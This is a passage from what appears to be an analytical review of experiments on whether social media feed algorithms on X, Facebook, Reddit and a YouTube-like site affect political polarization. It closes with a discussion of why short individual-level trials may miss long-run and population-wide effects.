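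According to the paper's summary, the five rankings combined reduced time spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, and increased it on X by 0.32. These figures are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankings alone, so the other three seem to have contributed nothing to them, probably because they began later and the statistical model had no control users with matching start dates. A simple average of the five rows in the table gives smaller changes of −0.29 on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. Four of the five rankings still did not reduce time on X, which is notable because critics and platforms often assume that a less hostile feed must be less engaging.

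The interventions had no significant overall effects on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of recent news. Even Add News did not improve news knowledge. The extension also displayed a question in the feed about whether the platform was making people angry, sad or disgusted, and the answers showed no effect. There were only about 2,300 answers, so this result does not rule out changes like those in the X experiment.

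### Missing responses and the claim of equilibrium

Fewer than 9,386 people provided evidence on attitudes. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and answered the first survey. Only 53 percent of these, or about 5,000 people, answered at least one of the two later surveys, and 40 percent answered the last. The researchers had hoped for up to 80 percent.

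The treatment can't have caused any of the losses in the first week, because the extension left all feeds unchanged for at least the first two weeks. The treated and control groups answered the later surveys at nearly the same rate, and those who answered were similar across groups on the characteristics the researchers checked. The comparison is therefore probably fair for those who stayed. But if the angriest users in every group left first, the results describe a calmer population than the one critics worry about.

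Stray and colleagues argue that six months was long enough to measure equilibrium effects, the effects that remain once people have finished adjusting and longer treatment would make no difference. They cite industry experience that users adjust to a new algorithm in about three months. But the extension's six months ran until February 2025, and the last survey took place before that, between 10 and 20 January. The rankings also started on different dates. The table gives the approximate length of treatment before each survey for people who had enrolled by the start.

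| | Before the survey of 29 October to 5 November | Before the survey of 10 to 20 January |
|---|---|---|
| Both bridging rankings, all platforms | 8 weeks | 18 to 19 weeks |
| Other three rankings, X and Reddit | 3 to 4 weeks | 14 to 15 weeks |
| Other three rankings, Facebook | 1 to 2 weeks | 12 to 13 weeks |

Nobody's attitudes were measured after six months of treatment. The main estimate combines the two surveys, and about 60 percent of the responses came from the earlier one, when some people's Facebook feeds had been different for barely a week. The three-month rule seems to be about how people use a platform, and there is no particular reason to expect feelings about a political party to settle on the same schedule.

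The results weakly suggest that the effect had leveled off. The two bridging rankings started a month earlier than the other three but reduced polarization only slightly more, by 0.029 SD compared with an average of 0.025. If the effect had been growing steadily, the difference should have been clear. But the rankings also differed in content, and the margins of error are large. Comparing the November and January effects among people who answered both surveys would be a better check.

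Even if researchers settled how these rankings affect individuals, they would know the effect only for an otherwise unchanged platform. If X adopted one of the rankings for everyone, politicians and other posters might also change what they wrote, which the experiment could not measure.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Naijia Liu and colleagues built their own video site so that they could control the recommendations completely. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they report four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. One group was offered two videos that took the same side as the last one and two that took the opposite side, while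 the other group was offered three on the same side and one on the opposite side. The videos and the links between them came from YouTube.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), almost all the differences in opinion were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04. Both exceptions came from one experiment on the minimum wage, in which conservatives with slanted recommendations moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. There were no detectable effects on affective polarization.

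The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole idea by showing participants a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalating series changed opinions no more than the constant one. Moderates who watched conservative videos ended up somewhat to the right of those who watched liberal ones, so the survey could detect persuasion.

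Liu and colleagues argue that their sessions, which averaged 23 minutes, were a serious test. In their review of similar experiments in the same journal, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and many of those studies found strong effects. But much of that research compares people who see a message with people who don't, whereas both groups here watched political videos from both sides. Participants chose at most four videos, so a difference of 12 percentage points amounts to about half a video, which was unlikely to change many minds about gun control.

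The researchers acknowledge that the site did not personalize its recommendations, so it could not adapt to a participant's reactions, and that a single session can't show what months of viewing would do. The experiments also varied which side the videos took but not how hostile they were. They are good evidence that a modest slant in recommendations doesn't quickly change policy views, but they provide little evidence about the effects of a feed full of insults.

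### Dose, duration and outcome

The experiments that measured political attitudes or behavior can be compared by how much they changed and for how long.

| Experiment | Change in what people saw | Length of treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues, demoting | 91% fewer hostile posts | 7 days | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues, adding | 23% more hostile posts | 7 days | Other party 2.5 degrees colder |
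| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings in the desktop browser | Mostly 3 to 19 weeks | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 73% lower average toxicity | 6 weeks | Own posts 25 to 30% less toxic; attitudes not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | Three of four recommendations on one side instead of two | 23 minutes | Almost no change in policy views |

The longest experiment did not have the largest effect. Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found on X, but the figures measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the other party, while the 1.5 degrees is how much the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties narrowed, as they warmed to the other party and cooled toward their own. If about half of the 1.5 degrees came from each change, feelings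 toward the other party warmed by less than one degree.

One likely reason is that the treatment was weaker in the longer experiment. Its participants spent an average of 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms in their desktop browsers, compared with 44 minutes on X alone in the shorter one. The bridging rankings also moved posts by only about 30 percent of the list's length, whereas Piccardi and colleagues made hostile posts almost disappear.

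If effects keep adding up, the difference in dose probably can't fully explain the results. If each week of a calmer feed permanently added 2.1 degrees of warmth, the total after 18 weeks would be 38 degrees. Reducing this in proportion to the time people spent in the altered feeds leaves about 7 degrees, well above the upper end of the confidence interval for the gap, which is roughly 3 degrees. The treatments differed too much for this to be a proper test, but the results fit better with an effect that appears within days and then stops growing.

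Neither experiment provides much evidence on whether effects last, because Piccardi and colleagues surveyed participants one day after the treatment, and Stray and colleagues surveyed theirs while the treatment was still running.

### Whether the original algorithm added the hostility

Piccardi and colleagues tested whether hostile posts polarize people, but they present their findings as causal evidence that feed algorithms do. X's algorithm is responsible for the effect only to the extent that it shows people more hostile posts than they would otherwise see.

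The audit by Milli and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the algorithm's contribution. It found that 46 percent of political tweets were hostile in the algorithmic feed and 38 percent in the chronological one. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed would therefore reduce the hostile share by 17 percent. If a 91 percent reduction makes people 2.1 degrees warmer, and the effect is proportional, a 17 percent reduction would make them 0.4 degrees warmer. Switching the other way would increase the hostile share by 21 percent. Since a 23 percent increase made people 2.5 degrees colder, a 21 percent increase should make them about 2.3 degrees colder.

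The two halves of the study therefore imply that the algorithm's effect is either negligible or as large as any effect reported in this section. The calculation also assumes that the audit and the experiment defined hostility the same way and that both feeds contain the same number of political posts, neither of which is certain.

A better approach is to remove the original algorithm and measure what changes. In an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India, Kalra (2025) replaced ranked posts with random ones for some users. Their exposure to hateful content about minorities fell by 27 percent, but their use of the platform fell by 35 percent. If the 27 percent refers to the number of hateful posts they saw, much of the decline could come from spending less time on the app, and the hateful share of their feeds may not have fallen.

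## Experiments that switch the platform's algorithm on or off

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to change the feeds of consenting users during the 2020 US presidential election. In summer 2023, researchers working independently of X paid nearly 5,000 of its users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Both projects tested the platforms' own algorithms and surveyed users' political attitudes.

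### Three changes to Facebook's feed

Three of the Meta experiments changed how Facebook ranked posts from 24 September to 23 December 2020. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the first, which gave some users a chronological feed instead of the default one. It covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). Another experiment, also led by Guess, removed reshared posts from the treated users' Facebook feeds. Facebook advertised this experiment to 14.6 million people, and 193,880 of them (1.3 percent) consented to take part in the research, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

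The remaining experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested whether echo chambers polarize people. Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups further down the feed for about half of the 23,377 participants. It used a classifier to estimate each user's political leaning, and gave each Page or group the average score of its audience. The change applied to everything these sources posted, including non-political posts such as holiday photos.

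The table compares the treated Facebook users with the control groups. The last two rows give relative changes in each kind of post's share of the feed.

| | Chronological feed | No reshared posts | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −21% | −5% | No significant change |
| Share from like-minded sources (53.7% in the control group) | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share from sources on the other side (20.7% in the control group) | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
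| Political posts | +15% | −20% | Slightly fewer |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | +69% | −33% | −28% |

The chronological feed also reduced the share of uncivil posts by almost half. In late 2020, Facebook's algorithm was therefore showing people a larger share of uncivil posts than the chronological feed did, but smaller shares of political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources. Uncivil posts still made up only about 3 percent of what people saw. Nyhan and colleagues' control group had 267 posts a day in their feeds, of which about 8 were uncivil, compared with about 7 in the treated group.

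Meta could not block publication, and the academics took no money from it for the work. The project appointed an outside observer, Michael Wagner, who judged the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

### Attitudes after six to thirteen weeks

None of the three changes had a detectable effect on affective polarization. The 95 percent confidence intervals were roughly −0.03 to 0.03 SD in all three experiments. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (Eckles, 2023) gives the interval for removing reshares as −0.005 to 0.030 SD among participants, so a sizable reduction in polarization is very unlikely.

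Nyhan and colleagues measured seven other attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, 0.056 SD, suggested that seeing fewer like-minded sources made people's votes and opinions of the candidates slightly more consistent with their ideology, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more on every measure. They also ran 272 tests for effects in particular groups, such as very ideological users or those who had seen the most like-minded content, and found none.

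These results are precise, but an interval of 0.03 SD on either side of zero still includes effects large enough to matter. Affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, or 0.026 SD in an average year. A change of that size could have gone undetected, as could the 0.027 SD reduction that Stray and colleagues found with their five alternative rankings. The two projects therefore do not conflict, although one reported a null result and the other a small effect.

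Eckles, a former Facebook employee, wrote down his predictions before seeing the results. He expected no effect on the survey outcomes larger than 0.02 SD and warned that the experiments would have trouble detecting effects that small. He was much less accurate about use of the platform, predicting that the chronological feed would reduce time on Facebook by 8 percent when the actual drop was 21 percent. He attributes the larger drop to a feedback loop in which people with a duller feed log in and post less, so they get fewer likes and comments and have even less reason to log in. If he is right, a test lasting a week would have understated the decline.

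The content changes could also have offset each other. Users with the chronological feed saw less incivility, which might reduce hostility, but also more politics and more untrustworthy sources, which might increase it. Iyer reports that these users spent some of the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube, which have their own engagement-trained feeds.

The experiment removed little hostility in absolute terms. Halving the uncivil posts in a typical participant's Facebook feed would remove about four a day, compared with about 15 hostile posts in the reranking experiment on X. This small number doesn't fully explain the null result, because adding only about four hostile posts a day on X had a measurable effect. But the X researchers had picked especially hostile posts, whereas Facebook's uncivil posts included rude remarks unrelated to politics.

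In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, users who were shown fewer posts from like-minded sources were more likely than the control group to comment on or reshare the ones they did see, by 0.13 SD. The treated users may have missed this content, or the posts that still reached them may have been the ones Facebook predicted they would like most.

The clearest effect on what participants knew was a drop in news knowledge. Those with the chronological feed scored 0.035 SD lower (interval, 0.008 to 0.061 lower), and the drop was about twice as large for those without reshares. Removing reshares cut political news from 6.2 to 2.5 percent of their feeds, so they had less chance to learn about it. When the researchers weighted the chronological-feed results to represent all US users, the drop was no longer statistically significant.

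The experiments tested only whether changing established users' feeds for three months would change those users' attitudes while everyone else's feeds stayed the same. Milli and colleagues point out that this design excludes any effect ranking has on what people post. A researcher from the project said in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that the findings do not mean social media played no part in creating polarization in the past.

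### Facebook's emergency changes

Facebook changed its algorithm while the experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. These changes altered the feeds of the control group in the experiment by Guess and colleagues, who did not report them. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that had been temporarily modified to limit such news.

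To estimate the difference this made, Bagchi and colleagues analyzed Meta's data on links that users had shared at least 100 times. Untrustworthy outlets' share of news views dropped by about 24 percent after 3 November 2020 and stayed lower until early March. They acknowledge that this period only partly overlaps with the experiment and that Guess and colleagues defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with repeated reports against them.

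The critique weakens the finding on untrustworthy content but probably doesn't reverse it. In the experiment, the algorithmic feed's share of such content was 41 percent lower than the chronological feed's, so it had 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in a chronological feed of the same length. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24 percent drop, applied throughout the experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed would have had about 78 (59/0.76) without them. The algorithm would still have reduced untrustworthy content, by 22 percent instead of 41.

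The effect of the emergency changes on the attitude results is harder to determine, because Bagchi and colleagues measured only exposure. Nyhan and colleagues surveyed attitudes between 4 and 18 November and again between 9 and 23 December, when the restrained algorithm was already in use. If Facebook's usual algorithm makes people more hostile, these surveys would have understated the benefit of changing it. But the results might have been null under the usual algorithm too, and nobody can now rerun the experiment to check.

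Guess and colleagues had written in their paper that the results might have been different if the treated group had seen a different alternative to Facebook's algorithm. The criticism is instead about what the control group saw. *Science*, which had published the paper, printed the criticism with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the editors wanted to attach a more prominent caveat to the paper's conclusions than a letter alone would provide.

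Bagchi and colleagues also point out that academics register their plans before an experiment, but platforms don't have to announce changes to their algorithms. A company that knew it was being studied could therefore improve its feed just for the study. They do not accuse Meta of doing this.

### Turning on the For You feed

Everyone in the Meta control groups had been using Facebook's algorithm before the study, so the experiments could only measure the effect of removing it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also measured the effect of starting to use an algorithm. Nature Asia summarized this study.

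X lets users choose between a chronological feed and the algorithmic For You feed, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. Through the polling firm YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 people completed a first survey, in which 76 percent said they used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them $2.50 to stay on it and take a second survey. An average of seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed that survey. The dropout rate was about 22 percent for both feeds, and about 85 percent of those who returned said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

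This design amounts to two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched the algorithm on and 626 left it off. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched the algorithm off and 1,918 left it on. The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations. For political opinions, positive numbers mean more conservative or pro-Kremlin views. A dagger marks results significant at the 5 percent level.

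| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (95% interval) | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14† (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11† (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08† (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12† (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12† (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 |
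| Partisanship and affective polarization combined | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. The first result was significant and the second was not, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The second experiment was three times as large as the first, and its p-value implies a confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 SD for the combined index, so a full reversal of −0.12 SD is far outside the interval.

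The average shift was modest. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, called the effects small by the usual conventions but noted that they appeared after only seven weeks (Dolan, 2026, *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*). The effects seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly changing, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

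The effect on affective polarization, which is more relevant to whether feeds make people hostile, is close to zero. The p-value for switching the algorithm on implies an interval of about −0.04 to 0.03 SD. This fits the lower of the two estimates based on the reranking experiment and the Twitter audit (0.4 degrees) better than the higher one (2.3 degrees). However, the index also includes partisanship, which rarely changes within weeks and could hide a small change in feelings.

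The experiment is therefore good evidence that a real ranking algorithm can change opinions on current issues, but not that it makes users angrier at their political opponents. Gauthier and colleagues classified posts by political leaning and type of account, not by tone, so it is also unknown how much hostile content the switch added to users' feeds.

### More activists and fewer news outlets

To find out what the switch changed, the researchers offered participants extra money to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts of both feeds. 784 people used it at the start of the study and 599 at the end.

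| Posts per 100 | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6 | 17.1 |
| Liberal | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| From political activists | 21.5 | 27.3 |
| From news outlets | 26.7 | 11.3 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4 | 51.6 |

Both feeds contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, perhaps because 46 percent of the participants were Democrats and 21 percent were Republicans. The algorithm added two or three conservative posts per 100 but removed about 15 posts from news outlets. Opinions may have shifted because people saw more conservative arguments or because they saw less reporting. For example, people who saw more news about the criminal investigations of Trump might have considered the investigations more legitimate. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

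Posts in the algorithmic feed were also far more popular, averaging 13,212 likes compared with 2,781. Promoting popular posts in general could favor activists over news outlets, even without any rule about politics.

### Newly followed accounts

The researchers also examined whom people followed after the seven weeks, using the accounts of 2,387 participants who shared their X usernames. Switching the algorithm on made people 0.18 SD more likely to follow conservative political activists (interval, 0.05 to 0.32). It had no significant effect on whether they followed liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

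The new accounts then affected the chronological feed. The extension recorded this feed even for people assigned to the algorithmic one, so the researchers could check what those people would have seen if they had switched back. Posts by conservative accounts were 60 percent more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in those of people who had never switched, a difference of 9 percentage points (interval, 2.6 to 15.5). There was no such difference before the treatment.

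This confirms the suspicion of Milli and colleagues that past recommendations affect the chronological baseline used in audits. On X, seven weeks were enough.

The change in whom people followed is also some of the best evidence for part of the mutual reinforcement cycle. The algorithm showed people activists, they followed some of them, and following them would bring more similar posts in either feed. The study doesn't show that the cycle produced ever more extreme feeds, because the researchers recorded the feeds only at the beginning and the end. The estimate for the chronological feeds is also imprecise. If the 599 people who used the extension at the end resembled the full sample, only about 145 of them had started on the chronological feed.

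Gauthier and colleagues use these follows to explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. Someone who has used the For You feed for years already follows the activists it introduced, so they still see those activists' posts in a chronological feed. The recorded feeds fit this explanation. Switching the algorithm off brought back many posts from news outlets and reduced those from liberal activists, but it did not significantly change the share of conservative posts.

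The follows are a less convincing explanation for why opinions first changed. People who had switched the algorithm on were still using it when they answered the second survey, so the For You feed could have influenced them directly. Some may also have followed conservative activists because their opinions had already changed. To test whether the follows mattered, the researchers would have had to prevent some users from adding accounts.

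### Lasting opinions or lasting exposure

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that initial exposure to X's algorithm has persistent effects on political attitudes. They infer this by combining results from two groups, since they never switched the algorithm on and then off for the same person. The people whose opinions moved were still using the algorithm at the end of the study. The people who switched it off had started using it long before the study, when nobody was measuring its effect on them.

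The average answers of all four groups make the inference easier to judge:

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities that were Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

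The three groups with recent exposure to the algorithm gave similar answers, and only the group that stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. This pattern is consistent with a few weeks of exposure being enough to shift people's answers to a new level, where they then stay.

After seven weeks, the newcomers to the algorithm had caught up with the people who had used it before the study, which also counts against a spiral. If the feed kept pushing its users further right every month, the earlier users should have been well to the right of the newcomers. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so other differences between them could be hiding a long-run effect or creating the appearance of a quick one.

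Even if the explanation based on follows is correct, it doesn't show that opinions outlast exposure, because people who switched the algorithm off still saw about as many conservative posts as before. If those posts had disappeared, people's opinions might have returned to the earlier level within weeks. This matters to regulators because giving users a chronological feed and a fresh start with the accounts they follow could undo the effect if it depends on continued exposure, but would come too late if the opinions last without it.

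Another difficulty is that many people in the chronological group had probably used the algorithmic feed before. Twitter introduced it in 2016, and it is X's default, so these people had actively chosen to leave it. If first exposure had a permanent effect, it should already have been present in this group, and switching the algorithm on again should have changed little. Their earlier exposure may have been short, or the algorithm may have promoted different accounts after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. But the effects of that earlier exposure may also have worn off.

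### The people who avoid the algorithm

The experiment randomized which feed people used during the seven weeks, but not which one they had used before. The difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off could therefore partly reflect existing differences between the people who had used each feed.

The 24 percent of participants who started on the chronological feed had chosen it themselves. They were slightly older than the other participants and used X more often, and more of them were white (82 versus 77 percent) and had a college degree (63 versus 56 percent). They were also more likely to use X for serious news (73 versus 68 percent). The algorithm removed more than half of the posts from news outlets, and that loss may have mattered more to them than to other users.

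Gauthier and colleagues tested whether such differences explain the asymmetry. They reweighted the chronological group to match the algorithmic group's demographics, and vice versa, and the results held. They also used all the data they had on participants to predict who would have started on the chronological feed. Responses to the treatment differed according to the feed people had actually started on, but not according to the predicted one.

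The second check shows that age, education and the other measured characteristics are not responsible. But one would expect the same result if some unmeasured trait led people both to avoid the algorithm and to react strongly to it. Gauthier and colleagues mention a desire for control as one possible trait. Someone who dislikes being steered might notice unfamiliar posts more, but might also resist them.

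The experiment showed that seven weeks of X's algorithm in the summer of 2023 made opinions on current issues more conservative among active American users who had chosen the chronological feed. It did not establish that the algorithm had earlier done the same to the other 76 percent, or that it would do so today. Musk had owned the company for less than a year at the time and did not endorse Trump until July 2024. X has also changed its ranking many times since the experiment. Widmer told Dolan that readers should not assume the same effects on other platforms or in other periods.

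### What the X result implies for Facebook

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the Meta experiments found no political effects because their participants had already been exposed to the algorithm. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, comparing studies that take something away from users to a test of the language app Duolingo in which long-time users stop for a week. The users would remain nearly as fluent, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing.

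The argument is sound, but it shows only that the Meta results are compatible with an earlier effect. They are equally compatible with no effect, since switching off an algorithm that had never changed users' political emotions or beliefs would also leave them unchanged.

Another reason to doubt that newly followed accounts explain the Facebook results is that Facebook's algorithm had fewer opportunities than X's to influence which accounts users followed. X's algorithm adds many posts by strangers, which gives users a constant supply of new accounts to follow. Facebook's feed in 2020 consisted mostly of posts from friends, Pages and groups that users had already chosen, though its algorithm could still have influenced those choices through reshares and suggestions.

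Nyhan and colleagues provide a weak test of whether long use of the platform matters. If years of use had made attitudes hard to reverse, people who joined Facebook more recently might have responded more to the change in their feeds. The researchers found no evidence that the effects varied with years since joining. But they say their design cannot capture the effects of earlier use, and that experiments with new users are needed.

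### Leaving the platform altogether

Deactivating an account removes both recommended posts and posts from accounts the user follows. If an algorithm continues to influence users through those followed accounts after it is switched off, leaving the platform should have larger political effects than changing the feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite deactivation experiments to support this idea, but the results are mixed.

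In 2018, a month away from Facebook reduced an index of political polarization by 0.16 SD (interval, 0.08 to 0.24). The index combined feelings about the parties with other measures, and a large part of the effect came from one of these, how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. The two measures of affective polarization did not change significantly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a week-long deactivation experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina found the opposite, with more animosity toward ethnic out-groups among people who had left Facebook.

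The largest deactivation experiment, part of the Meta project, involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Those who left Facebook became slightly less emotionally polarized and were somewhat less likely to report voting for Trump, but the researchers did not consider either result significant after correcting for the number of outcomes. The change in reported votes is in the direction one would expect from the X experiment, in which switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right.

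Even if leaving Facebook had a clear effect, that would be weak evidence about the effects of ranking, because people who deactivate their accounts also lose their friends' messages, their local groups and much of their news, all of which they would keep with a chronological feed.

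## What short experiments on individual users cannot measure

When Stray and colleagues last surveyed their participants, some had used an altered feed for more than four months, which is long for this kind of research. Their phones still showed the ordinary feed, and so did their friends' devices. Critics of engagement-trained feeds, however, worry about what happens when a whole population uses them for years.

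### The long-run effect and what a trial estimates

Imagine two versions of the next five years in one country. In one, everyone on a platform has an engagement-trained feed (A), and in the other, everyone has a different feed (B), such as a chronological one. For any outcome, such as anger, warmth toward the other party or belief in a false claim:

long-run effect = average outcome if everyone has A for years − average outcome if everyone has B for years

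"A" has to mean a method of learning, not a fixed formula, because X changed its weights several times in the second half of 2026 alone. The difference includes all the effects of the choice of feed, such as changes in what friends share, what politicians learn to post and what the system learns from millions of users.

A typical trial gives B to a few thousand people for some weeks while everyone else keeps A, then compares them with similar people who kept A. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, describes the same gap in the debate about teenagers' mental health. The theory there is that joining social media harmed teenagers over several years in which nearly all their friends joined too, but the trials mostly ask individual users to quit for one to three weeks. Felton concludes, without endorsing the theory, that small effects in such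 trials are little evidence against it. The same reasoning applies to political feelings.

### Effects that fade and effects that add up

Suppose each week of feed A adds 0.02 SD of hostility toward the other party, and a share d of the accumulated effect fades each week. The effect after n weeks is then:

Eₙ = (1 − d)Eₙ₋₁ + 0.02

If d is above zero, the effect levels off at 0.02/d. The inputs are invented, but they show how much depends on d:

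| Share that fades each week (d) | After 7 weeks | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 SD | 1.04 SD | 5.2 SD |
| 0.1 | 0.10 SD | 0.20 SD | 0.20 SD |
| 0.5 | 0.04 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.04 SD |

An effect of 5.2 SD is implausibly large, so a weekly effect of this size would eventually have to fade or level off. That still leaves a wide range of possible long-run effects.

Researchers face the problem in reverse, because they know the result of the trial but not the weekly effect or d. If a trial finds an effect of 0.10 SD after seven weeks, each of these histories fits:

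| d | Added each week | After 3 weeks | After 7 weeks | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.74 SD |
| 0.1 | 0.019 SD | 0.05 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.19 SD |
| 0.5 | 0.050 SD | 0.09 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD |

An extra survey in the third week could reveal fast fading, but it could hardly distinguish slow fading from none. The estimates for those two cases differ by only 0.01 SD, and even the very large Meta experiments had margins of error of about 0.03 SD.

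Null results have the same ambiguity. Suppose a trial rules out effects above 0.03 SD after 13 weeks, roughly as the Meta experiments did for affective polarization. The long-run effect can't exceed 0.04 SD if 10 percent of the effect fades each week, but it could reach 0.6 SD in five years if nothing fades.

Mutual reinforcement between the feed and the user would be even harder to see in a short trial. If nothing fades and this reinforcement makes the weekly addition grow by 2 percent a week, the effect is 0.15 SD instead of 0.14 after seven weeks, and 1.8 SD instead of 1.04 after a year.

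None of the feed experiments followed people long enough after the treatment to estimate d, the share of an effect that fades each week. It probably differs between outcomes. Anger at a post may fade within the hour, while a belief about an election could last for years. Stray and colleagues' claim that their experiment reached equilibrium therefore depends on the value of d. At d = 0.1, an effect reaches 85 percent of its final size after 18 weeks, but at d = 0.02 it reaches only 30 percent.

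An effect can also change direction over time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that people who give up smoking for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look healthy. Someone who loses a favorite feed might likewise be annoyed at first and calmer later. Felton mentions the opposite possibility, that quitting a feed lifts people's mood only while the change is new. Estimates from short experiments can therefore err in either direction.

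### Past exposure that removal does not undo

Most participants in feed experiments had already used the algorithm for years. Felton gives the example of a 16-year-old who joined social media at 14. A three-week quitting trial compares two years of use plus three more weeks with two years of use followed by three weeks off. The long-run question is how two years of use compares with no use at all.

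Slow fading alone does not make a removal trial misleading. At d = 0.1, a long-time user in the example has an accumulated effect of 0.20 SD. Seven weeks without the algorithm would reduce it to about 0.10 SD, 0.10 below users who kept the algorithm. A new user would gain the same 0.10 SD in seven weeks, so a trial that adds the algorithm and one that removes it would measure effects of the same size.

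A trial that removes the algorithm can miss its long-run effect if that effect has a ceiling and hardly fades. Suppose the feed can raise hostility by at most 0.2 SD, and the increase is permanent. A new user might get most of that increase in seven weeks, but long-time users reached the ceiling long ago and stay there whether or not they keep the algorithm. The removal trial would show no effect, although the long-run effect is 0.2 SD. The X experiment, in which only switching the algorithm on moved opinions, fits this pattern.

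Any bias in removal trials is therefore toward zero. Studying new users avoids this bias, but people who have never used an algorithmic feed are scarce and unusual. Felton notes that the two kinds of trial can't share participants.

### Friends and posters who keep the old feed

Interference occurs when the treatment of some users affects others. Felton compares it to one person quitting smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers. The quitter still breathes the neighbors' smoke, so the benefit is smaller than if everyone had quit.

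Write Y(own feed, others' feed) for a person's outcome. A trial with few participants estimates the local effect of switching from A to B, and the long-run question concerns the global effect:

local effect = Y(B, A) − Y(A, A)

global effect = Y(B, B) − Y(A, A)

The difference between the two is Y(B, B) − Y(B, A), the effect of other people's switch on someone who has already switched. No comparison within a small trial can measure this effect, because nobody in the trial lives among people who all have B.

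Suppose a user of feed A sees ten more hostile posts a day than they would if nobody used feed A. Four appear because of how the feed ranks posts for this user. Friends share another three after seeing hostile posts in their own feeds, and the last three come from people who have learned that hostile posts get more attention. Moving only this user to feed B removes just the first four. The other six reach treated and control users alike, so comparing the two groups does not measure their effect.

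Recruiting participants who don't know one another prevents the treated group from affecting the control group, so the experiment can soundly estimate the effect of changing one person's feed. It still can't measure the effect of changing everyone's feed, because the people around each participant keep the old one.

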